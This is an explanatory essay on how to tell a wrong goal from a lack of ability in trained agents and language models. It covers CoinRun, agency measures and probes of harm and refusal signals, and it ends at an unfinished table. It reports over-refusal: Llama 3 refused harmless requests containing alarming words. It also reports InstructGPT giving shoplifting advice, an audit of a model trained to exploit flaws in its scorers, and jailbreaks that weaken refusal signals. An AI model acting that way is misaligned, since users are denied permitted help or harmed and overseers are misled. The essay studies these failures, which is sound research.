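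By Tucker's standard, the network miscomputes if the designers wanted it to steer towards the coin. But this verdict applies equally to an agent that can't detect the coin and to one that detects it but doesn't pursue it, because both compute the wrong moves. To tell them apart, we would need a standard for the parts of the network as well as for the whole. Engineers give each gate in a chip a job, but Buda and colleagues argue that a trained network has no functional specification of its own, because what it does emerges from training. Nobody gave any part of the CoinRun network the job of detecting coins. We can report that a feature responds more clearly to coins beside walls than to coins elsewhere, but this is a failure only if the feature was supposed to respond to all coins.

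Tucker also explains how a part can make a distinction that the whole does not. In his example, one component reacts differently to three ranges of voltage and passes its output to a second component that reacts to only two, so the device made of both is sensitive to only two. In the same way, a network's early layers might distinguish a ledge with a coin from a bare ledge while the agent moves the same way in both cases. "The network detects the coin" and "the agent can't tell whether there is a coin" could then both be true, because the first is about a part and the second is about the whole.

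### A goal inside a search process

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines goals by internal structure. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. When training produces a network that does this, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

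The behavioural objective is whatever an agent appears to pursue, so even an agent that does no internal search has one. Langosco and colleagues use this behavioural notion, stating that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The CoinRun agent may therefore have the wrong goal in the behavioural sense and no goal in the structural sense.

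The structural notion makes a goal failure easier to define. Suppose a CoinRun agent searches by listing possible routes, predicting where each one leads, scoring the results and taking the best. If it never lists a route to the moved coin, it lacks ability because its search is too narrow. If it lists the route but predicts that there is no coin on it, it has a false belief. If it predicts the coin correctly but still scores the end wall higher, it has the wrong objective. An observer would see the agent run to the end in all three cases, but someone who could read the list, the predictions and the scores would know which error had occurred.

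Trained networks don't come with these components labelled, and they may not have them. A network could instead choose moves using many habits that worked in training. It might competently do a lot of damage in a new situation, but a definition that covers only systems with an internal search would miss it. A network could also search using a learned estimate, like the CoinRun critic's, that combines what it predicts and what it values into one number. Researchers could then read that number exactly but be unable to separate it into a belief and a goal.

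### When the levels should agree

Accounts of a network at different levels can't all be right if they imply different behaviour. Verdicts can differ more easily, because each one assumes a job for whatever it judges. For example, the agent's job might be to get the coin, and a feature's job to pick out coins. We should expect the verdicts to agree when one part of the network detects the target wherever it is, another part ranks the options, and the agent acts on the ranking. A researcher could then trace a missed coin to one part or the other.

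In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. They used simple classifiers on the network's activations to read off, many steps ahead, the directions in which the agent was going to move and push boxes. When they changed the activations to represent a different plan, the agent tended to follow it. This supports treating the plan as a real part of the agent's workings. But reading the agent's planned route doesn't show what it would pursue if boxes and targets no longer went together as they had in training.

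Anthropic researchers found a smaller example when they studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Before the model began the second line, its network represented words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Here the behavioural and internal analyses lead to the same conclusion, that the model was writing towards a particular word.

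Finding a goal that covers many situations is harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams that didn't know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included inspecting the model's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The exercise shows that internal evidence can help identify a goal, although the researchers had planted this one and so knew the right answer.

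A similar intervention on a CoinRun network could test Hilton's two explanations. A researcher could identify the coin feature on ordinary levels, as he suggested, and then strengthen it at the coin's position on a level where the coin has moved. If the agent then turned aside for the coin, the later layers would be able to use a coin signal when they received one, which would favour failed detection. If it ran on, the later layers would probably be ignoring the signal, as expected of an agent with the wrong goal. If it turned aside only when the coin was beside a wall, the later layers would be using the signal only in the setting seen in training, and the network would have no clear boundary between detecting the coin and having it as a goal.

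## What could make one classification correct rather than a choice of the observer?

Suppose a researcher strengthens the network's coin signal and the agent still runs past the coin. One colleague might call this proof that the agent has the wrong goal, and another might reply that its later layers could not use the signal. To settle the argument, they would need a standard for choosing between descriptions. They could prefer the most economical description of the behaviour, the one that correctly predicts the effect of changing part of the system, or the one that stays accurate in the widest range of situations. Each standard rules out some descriptions. When several remain, philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about which one is correct.

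### The more economical explanation

The calculation that Langosco and colleagues used to tell a misdirected walker from a lost one comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The observer lists possible goals and possible devices, which are rules that map what a system receives to what it does, and gives each one a weight before seeing any behaviour. Averaging over each list then gives the probability of the observed run, τ, on the hypothesis that the system is a device and on the hypothesis that it is an agent:

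M_device(τ) = Σ w(d) × p(τ given device d)

M_agent(τ) = Σ w(u) × p(τ given goal u)

If the observer thinks agents and devices equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given τ) = M_agent(τ) / (M_agent(τ) + M_device(τ)).

Each agent on the list takes a best action most of the time and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. In one of the test runs, a figure on a grid took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The calculation still classed it as an agent, because so few routes lead to that balloon that reaching it at all was strong evidence of agency. It classed another figure, which followed the walls, as a device, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted its moves better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

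The probability of a whole run is tiny, so researchers report its negative natural logarithm, which works like a cost. The higher the cost, the worse the hypothesis explains the run. If a is the agent cost and d the device cost, the formula becomes

P(agent given τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)).

The table applies this to the costs that Langosco and colleagues report for three of their scripted walkers.

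| Walker | Agent cost | Device cost | Probability of an agent, recomputed | Probability reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old square | 14.1 | 30 | Above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |

For the misdirected walker, a − d is −15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are about 8 million to 1. For the lost walker, the difference is 3 and e³ is about 20, so the probability of an agent is 1/21, or 0.047. The published figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

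The lost walker counts as a device only by a narrow margin, and neither hypothesis explains its path well. Orseau and colleagues found a similarly poor fit for a figure that moved at random for 100 steps. So "device" can mean merely that no goal on the list explains the run.

The method distinguishes purposeful walking from aimless walking, but not a wrong goal from a false belief. Langosco and colleagues treat every accessible square as a possible goal and assume that the walker knows where its goal is. Suppose we add a walker that wants to reach the goal marker but believes the marker is still on its old square. At each step, it moves with the same probabilities as a walker that wants to reach the old square itself, so the run can't change the odds between the two. If the observer thought a wrong goal was ten times likelier than a false belief before the run, it is still ten times likelier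 afterwards.

Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows an agent to have a mistaken model of its surroundings and to correct it as it learns. This can help classify the failure when the walker comes within sight of the marker's new position and keeps going, since a walker with a false belief about the marker's position should have corrected it. But that inference assumes that the walker has the ability to recognise the marker.

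Giving shorter descriptions more weight would break the tie, but in a single run it would favour the wrong goal even when the real error was a false belief. "Wants the old square" is shorter than "wants the marker and believes it is on the old square". In the same way, an assistant who brings apples to an employer who prefers oranges would always be said to want apples, because "wants to please her and believes she likes apples" is longer. The longer description becomes the simpler one only when it explains more. If the assistant buys pears for one employer and plums for another, depending on what he has heard about each, a single wish to please explains purchases that would otherwise require a separate desire for each fruit. A single run does not contain that kind of variation. Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity does not single out the sensible division into goal and planner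 even when the record of behaviour is complete.

The verdict also depends on what the observer puts on the list. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the figure headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device cost was 64.5, while the agent cost was 92.1 if agents had to keep one goal throughout and 30.3 if they could switch. By the formula above, the figure is almost certainly a device if the list includes only agents with a fixed goal, but almost certainly an agent if it includes agents that can switch.

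The classification also depends on how the observer penalises computation. If the observer penalises devices for the computing time they use but doesn't penalise agents for planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising long descriptions of goals more heavily. They conclude that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

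### Changing part of the system

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to measuring agency by economy of description for a different reason: the measure considers only what a system actually does and ignores what it would do in other circumstances. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but nobody would say that it is trying to. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger stopper, while the rock would stay the same.

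The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives this way of thinking a general form. Roughly, one thing causes another if somebody could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by some other route. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, so the barometer isn't a cause of the storm. On this account, saying that the agent missed the coin because it wanted something else means that changing what it wanted, while leaving its eyesight and skills alone, would have led it to the coin.

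Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, heading right succeeds with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice will head left instead.

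A further test shows whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake or only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse still adjusts to the ice to end up on the right, it cares about being there, and if it stops adjusting, it cared only about the cheese. The same test would work for an agent that might value the end wall either for itself or as a place to find coins.

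Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the network it produces, because a frozen network can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone turned the heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat would go on as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. By this standard, the frozen CoinRun network has no goal of its own, and the system that adapts is the network together with the training that shaped it.

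The test also requires a competent subject. The mouse must learn that the ice has changed, and the proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that they always choose the best available action. A mouse that keeps heading right might not care about cheese, or it might not have noticed the change. The causal test can distinguish these explanations only after someone has established that the mouse noticed.

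MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, relax the requirement of competence. Their measure asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. It allows any degree of competence, represented by a number β that is zero for random choice and grows as the system chooses the better option more reliably. For each choice, the score compares two logarithms:

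score = average of [ln(probability of the choice, given the goal and β) − ln(1 / number of options)],

with β set to whatever value predicts best. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't influence.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how strongly its choices depend on the cheese, not whether it seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could add a minus sign to show the direction. The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one the designers set, even when the system does everything right. When they enlarged the rewarded area in their grid game from one square to as many as four, the best policy went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares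 predicted its behaviour better than the full reward did. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting goal was the agent's actual goal would conclude that a faultless agent had learned too narrow a goal.

When a system has separate parts, researchers can intervene on one at a time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to and a reward model that scores the predicted results. Suppose the reward model wrongly favours the end wall over the coin, and the transition model misjudges jumps, so the agent often falls into pits. Improving the transition model would prevent the falls, but the agent would then reach the wall instead of the coin more reliably. Since the same change reduces one failure and worsens the other, it is good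 evidence that the two are different.

Ngo and colleagues describe an existing agent of this type, PlaNet. It also has a learned model of its current situation, so researchers could retrain that model to fix a detection failure without changing the reward model. A single network that turns pictures into button presses has no such separate parts. Ngo and colleagues expect these networks to increasingly represent outcomes and plan towards them as AI develops, but they say it is an open question how far existing ones do so.

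For the CoinRun agent, an experimenter can at least change the game, the input or the training. The table gives the predictions of two simple readings. On the first, the agent detects the coin, but its goal is to reach the end of the level. On the second, its goal is to reach the coin, but it fails to detect the coin when it isn't at the end.

| Change | If it wants the end | If it misses the coin | Status | Main confound |
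|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the coin larger or brighter | It runs past | It turns aside for the coin | Hypothetical | The network may not treat the altered object as a coin |
| Supply the coin's position as an extra input | It ignores the input | It goes to the position | Hypothetical | The network must first learn to use the input, which may change its goal |
| Make the end wall permeable | It stops at the wall or comes back | No clear prediction | Tested: it ran through | Nothing lay beyond the wall in training |
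| Train briefly on levels with moved coins | It improves quickly | It improves slowly | Partly tested: it improved quickly | Detection may be easy to learn, or the old goal may slow learning |

The second row would be especially hard to interpret. Suppose the experimenters added an arrow pointing to the coin and trained the agent to use it on the original levels, where it would always point towards the end of the level. If the agent later followed the arrow to a moved coin, its goal might be to reach the coin, or it might have learned to follow arrows, in which case the arrow would have become another proxy.

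The permeable wall is evidence against the wall being the agent's goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent could see a coin. Whether the brief training points to a goal failure or a capability failure depends on how much tuning counts as quick.

An agent may also fail in both ways, in which case testing one repair at a time can mislead. Suppose an agent takes a moved coin only if it both detects the coin and wants it, and it does neither. Making the coin conspicuous won't change its behavior, and neither will making it want coins it can't detect. An experimenter who tried only the first repair might conclude that detection was not the problem. By Woodward's standard, both defects are causes, because correcting either one would matter if the other were already corrected. The experimenter should therefore try the repairs together as well as separately. If only the combined repair works,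 neither "goal failure" nor "capability failure" is a complete diagnosis.

### Descriptions that survive new situations

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness only in the situations a system normally meets, which they regard as a limitation. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different places. They suggest that one might distinguish a system's true goals from spurious ones by checking which goals still predict its behaviour when the situation changes.

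Woodward similarly valued generalisations that hold under many interventions, because they are more useful for explaining and controlling a system than ones that break at the first. Of the CoinRun agent's candidate goals, "reach the coin" fails when the coin moves, and "reach the end wall" fails when the wall is permeable. "Move right" holds under both changes, but it might fail in a mirror-image level, where the character starts on the right and the way through leads left. An agent that had learned to get through levels would go left, while one that had learned to move right would press against the right-hand wall.

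The only description that holds under every change is a complete record of what the network does with every possible picture, which would be far too long to use. An observer must therefore balance how many changes a description covers against its length, and must decide which changes count. If changes of contrast count, then "move right" fails too, because the agent lost its abilities when the contrast changed. Most people would say that the agent was failing to pursue its goal, and would not revise the goal they attribute to it. That relies on a prior judgement that contrast affects ability and the coin's position does not, so invariance can't be the source of that judgement.

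Two descriptions may also hold up equally well. If they are compatible, as "moves right" and "doesn't detect coins away from walls" would be, the observer can keep both. If each works where the other fails, as with the maze agent that sought both the cheese and the corner, a description that combines them predicts better than either alone.

The hardest case is a pair of descriptions that predict the same behavior in every situation but give opposite verdicts. A wrong goal and a false belief can form such a pair. The misdirected walker could be described as wanting the old square, or as wanting the marker but believing it is on the old square. These descriptions seem to differ about what the walker would do if told where the marker was, but this walker could not be told. Langosco and colleagues generated its runs by taking the shortest path to a stored position, and that procedure had no way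 to take in new information and did not represent the marker separately from the position. Moving the marker again would not rule out either description, because the belief could be as resistant to change as the desire.

There is no good reason to believe that a hidden fact makes one description of that walker true. If a system can take in information, though, telling it where the marker is can distinguish the two descriptions, much as telling the assistant about the oranges would. The same walk to the wrong square could therefore have a definite explanation for a more capable system but not for a simple script.

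### How much depends on the observer?

Some people hold that a system's goals are facts about its internal workings, which an observer may find or miss. Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, which fits this view, a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) defends a similar view of agency, arguing that only systems with a certain class of information processing can have it, regardless of the observer.

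The best objection is that finding an inner state doesn't settle what it represents. Researchers might find a score that drives every choice and still dispute whether it stands for coins or for yellow shapes beside walls, as philosophers dispute what the frog's brain state stands for. A defender can reply that this dispute concerns fine detail. If researchers can show that the state responds to coins in many places and steers the agent towards them, it clearly isn't a score for reaching the wall, though there may be no precise word for what it represents. This reply works for systems that have such a state, but it doesn't identify a goal for a network whose behaviour comes from many separate habits.

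At the opposite extreme, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires choices that the system itself doesn't determine. An observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when identifying the causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame.

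Their point about boundaries applies to the missed coin, because an observer can count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers. Suppose the early layers fail to register a moved coin. If those layers are part of the agent, the agent perceives poorly, but if they are part of its surroundings, the agent acted sensibly on input that left out the coin. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in systems that, like the CoinRun agent, have an actor and a critic. Their detailed model has two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict reward accurately. Their coarser model has one agent that tries to get reward, and they consider both models accurate.

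*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and nobody can choose her speed once the frame is fixed. The comparison only partly helps, because physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a rigorous definition of a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports, since several boundaries may be plausible without being equally good for a given question.

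*Agency in Physics* (2020) goes further and treats agency as a way of describing events. When physicists write that an agent compresses a gas, they ignore whatever made the piston move, which could be a person's decision or the wind. On this account, the agent is whichever system's physical links the description leaves out. This may be right about the "free" agent in a physics textbook, but it doesn't distinguish the person from the wind, and only the person can have the wrong goal.

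Dennett looked for a position between these extremes in his essay "Real Patterns" (1991). He argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. An observer who overlooks them misses something, since she has to work much harder to make the same predictions. But two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, one of them simpler but with more exceptions. Dennett accepted that both patterns might be real, and that there need be no deeper fact that settles which one gives the person's actual beliefs.

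For the CoinRun agent, this test gives a clear answer in most cases. Under "wants the coin but keeps making mistakes", nearly every run past a coin is an exception, while "moves right" is just as short and has few exceptions. A critic can object that the rock in the pipe also fits a short description, "it keeps the water back", though it isn't trying to do anything. Dennett's defenders can answer that the goal adds nothing to a plain description of the rock's size and position, whereas a chess program's goal of winning makes its moves much easier to predict. The test leaves close cases open, as Dennett thought it should.

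In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis offered a way to reduce the number of close cases. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which share them really are alike, and that an interpreter should prefer to attribute thoughts about natural properties. On this view, people mean green rather than grue, and plus rather than quus, partly because green and plus are more natural. The same rule excludes the goal "reach the coin until deployment and the end of the level afterwards" without relying on how people have used the words.

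Lewis thought the most natural properties belong to fundamental physics, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of those physical ones. "Coin" and "end of the level" are both far from fundamental physics. Definition length would still rank them, but in a game the ranking depends on where the definitions start. In the program's code, a coin is a single type of object. In the image the network receives, a coin is a complicated arrangement of pixels, while "further right" is simple. The image is probably the better starting point for predicting what a network will learn, and the code is closer to what the designers meant. Naturalness therefore works well for excluding bizarre goals but much less well for choosing between the wrong goal and the right one.

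The purpose of the inquiry could also decide the classification. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as a possible principle for choosing a frame, which they trace to Dennett. Someone who wants to know where the agent will run next needs the description that predicts best, which is "moves right". An engineer who wants to fix the agent needs to know whether changing its training will be enough or whether its network also needs help detecting coins. The two may label the same failure differently without contradicting each other.

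People may choose the purpose that suits them. A company that wants its product's failure to look harmless could call it a lack of skill and promise that the next version will be better. But that promise is a prediction, and it can turn out false. If the next version is more skilful and goes to the wrong place more often, as in the example of the better transition model, the label was a bad one for the company's own purpose. The purpose determines which question to ask, and an intervention can answer many of those questions. It can't answer a question when nothing in the system could make a difference to the answer, as with the walker that had only a stored position to go to.

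## When a language model helps with something harmful, did it fail to recognise the harm or disregard it?

In 2022, OpenAI published an answer in which its language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's ratings of its answers. Shah and colleagues list the answer as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that few of the training questions were harmful. On harmless questions, a model that always gives an informative answer does just as well as one that does so only when the answer is harmless. They describe the goal InstructGPT seems to have learned as "be informative, even when harmful".

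The ratings may also have been at fault. OpenAI told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case, the model would have learned what the ratings rewarded, which is not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for harmful questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is unclear.

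Even if the ratings were sound, the verdict would still depend on which abilities the task requires. Shah and colleagues list two for InstructGPT, answering questions and grammar. If the task also requires recognising harmful questions, the model may have lacked a skill it needed.

At least three explanations fit the answer. The model may not have registered that the advice would do harm. It may have registered the harm, but this made no difference to what it wrote. Or the harm may have counted against answering, but less than helpfulness counted in favour. We can't tell which explanation is right from the answer alone, just as we can't tell from seeing an agent run past a coin whether it doubts that the object is a coin or places little value on coins.

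Harmless output can be equally uninformative about whether a model recognised the harm. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made InstructGPT, gave no advice on stealing when it received the same question, but added more questions, including one about getting away with murder. It was probably continuing the text as a list.

### Looking for harm and refusal inside a model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference in the activations of three open models, Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2 Instruct, which have 7 or 8 billion weights each. (Their first author is Jiachen Zhao, not the Mingde Zhao who studied planning agents.)

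A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and computes activations for each one. In chat models, a few fixed closing markers follow the user's request, and the model reads them before it starts its reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last of these markers. The model has read the whole request by both points.

At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

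score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Here h is the list of activations for the request, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A request with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.1, and any score above zero counts as harmful.

At the end of the request, a model's activations for harmful requests it had wrongly answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and its activations for harmless requests it had wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the last closing marker, these activations instead resembled those for requests that had received the same response. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm first and the decision to refuse slightly later.

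A model may not use a signal that researchers can read in its activations, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which they call the harmfulness direction. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them. A refusal direction, computed in a similar way at the last closing marker, made it refuse all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

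They then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction concerns harm, because a signal that only made the model uncooperative should have made "No" more likely.

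Finally, they turned the score into a detector and applied it to errors that they had not used to build it.

| Model | Harmful requests it answered that the detector read as harmful | Harmless requests it refused that the detector read as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 54.6% | 91.6% |

For Llama 2, the detector found a harm signal before nearly all the harmful answers. For the other two models, it classified as harmless more than four in ten of the harmful requests they answered, so a failure to recognise harm is a plausible explanation for many of those answers. The detector could also have missed a signal, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request. They also found that attempts to get round a model's safeguards often weakened the refusal signal and left the harm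 signal strong, though some weakened the harm signal too.

### Do later studies agree?

Zhao and colleagues offered their result as proof that such a separation exists, and warned that it might not hold in larger models. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate directions for harm and refusal in five families of models and worked with models of up to 72 billion weights. In Llama 3.1, the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in the late ones. The harm signal can also appear while the model is writing a harmful reply, even if it was weak when the model read the request, so a test of whether the model recognised the harm can give different results at those two points.

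*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation between detecting harm and refusing in a multilingual model. The middle layers detected harm, but in every layer the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly unrelated to the harm direction. Adding the harm direction once, in the middle of the network, had an effect that disappeared before the output.

In contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two directions closely aligned wherever both could be estimated, with similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the highest attainable value. One possible explanation is that the studies measured at different points in the network, since the degree of separation differed between layers in Llama 3.1.

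Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked which information refusal depends on. He swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs, and measured how much of a full swap's effect on refusal and on moral judgement each partial swap reproduced. As he widened the swap from 1 to 3, 8 and 16 directions of moral content, the share for judgement rose from 5% to 46%, 59% and 66%. The share for refusal rose from 3% to 27%, then levelled off at 22% and 24%. He concludes that refusal in this model responds to a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the broader moral information that the model uses for judgement.

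That supports the idea that a model can register something without using it in its decision, but the evidence is limited. The confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The pattern also differs between models. In Llama 3.1, refusal used moral content about as broadly as judgement did (85% against 79%), and the result for Qwen2.5 was indeterminate.

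Reblitz-Richardson also tried to repeat the test in which a harm direction changes a model's judgements. The harm direction changed 33% of the replies in a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. In Llama 3.1, it changed 23% at first, but when he compared it with random directions of the same size, the harm direction changed none and pushed replies towards "safe". The finding that harm can be read from a model's activations has therefore held up better than the finding that the harm direction controls what the model judges to be harmful.

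### A weak harm signal

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages and 43.9% in the rarest. Aziz and colleagues write that a failure to recognise harm and a failure to act on it are "observationally indistinguishable" here, so they too examined the models' activations.

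A harm direction computed from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore still had some information about harm. But harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower, often below the range in which the models refuse.

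This evidence does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. A lower score might mean that the model recognises harm less clearly in those languages, or that it requires too strong a signal before it refuses. When a smoke alarm stays silent in a smoky room, someone could likewise blame a weak sensor or a trigger set too high, and adjusting either would make the alarm go off.

Adding more of the harm direction restored many refusals in the rare languages. In those cases, the harm signal could clearly affect the answer, which counts against the explanation that the model registered the harm but gave it no weight. That explanation remains possible for the requests that the model still did not refuse.

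### Refusing harmless requests

Models also make the opposite error, over-refusal, in which they refuse harmless requests. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of test questions that includes harmless ones with alarming words such as "kill" or "strangle". When Zhao and colleagues put these questions to Llama 3, it refused to explain how to "sever my employment with a company" and suggested a career counsellor.

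If the model misread the question as a request for help with violence, this was a failure of ability. But the detector classified most of the refused harmless requests as harmless, including all those that Llama 2 refused. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that the activations for such requests overlap with those for requests that a model answers. A model that recognises a request as harmless and refuses anyway may have learned a rule such as "refuse when there are alarming words". Those words are a proxy for harm, much as the end of the level was a proxy for the coin. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a refusal or have learned a trigger.

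Over-refusal makes refusal rates weaker evidence that a model recognises harm. A model that refused every request would refuse all the harmful ones, but it might not recognise any of them as harmful. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. In the rarest languages, their models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests, which gives a difference of about 34 percentage points. The true rate for harmless requests is probably somewhat lower than 9.8%, because the language model they used to label the answers mistook other answers for refusals more often than it missed real refusals.

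### What would it mean for a model to know?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers risks from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not know that its output will lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, a system running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

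The question about stealing counts as misuse because the user wanted help with something harmful. The 2025 paper excludes harm that the user asked for from its separate category of mistakes. But a case can belong to several of the paper's categories, and a developer still has to work out why the model complied.

The verdict then depends on what "knowingly" means. An output counts as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. A factor counts if a probe, a small classifier trained on the system's activations, could detect it, even if the system can't put it into words. A reason is extrinsic if it lies in the outside world, as when a system makes a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

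By this standard, Llama 2 "knew" that most of the harmful requests it answered were harmful, because a detector could identify the harm from its activations. The standard seems too loose if that signal played no part in the answer. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug without opening the patient's file doesn't know about the allergy recorded there, even though the hospital has the information.

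One stricter standard would count a model as knowing that a request is harmful only if it could use that information for some purpose, such as answering correctly when asked whether the request could cause harm. An even stricter standard would require the information to affect the model's response to the request. A model that registers the harm but gives it no weight would then not count as knowing, although it is at least as worrying as one that weighs the harm but gives more weight to helpfulness.

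The definition also requires the factor to be a reason for the output. If the harm signal had no effect, the more natural reason is a general tendency to give informative answers. The designers would not endorse that tendency when the answers do harm, so the output would count as misaligned. But a model with no harm signal could have the same tendency, so the definition risks classing nearly all harmful answers as misalignment, even those from a model that can't recognise harm. That fits poorly with one of the paper's own examples of a mistake, in which AI systems failed to recognise sarcasm and repeated advice to add glue to pizza.

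The broad definition makes more sense as a guide to remedies, and Shah and colleagues group the risks for that purpose. If a probe can detect information about the harm inside the model, developers can learn of the harm before the answer goes out, whatever part that information played in the model's decision. The 2025 paper calls this approach informed oversight, meaning that a system's overseers learn everything it "knew" when it produced an output. This would not have helped in the funeral case, because no inspection of the system would have revealed the funeral.

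### Which remedy follows?

The proposed remedies differ with the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
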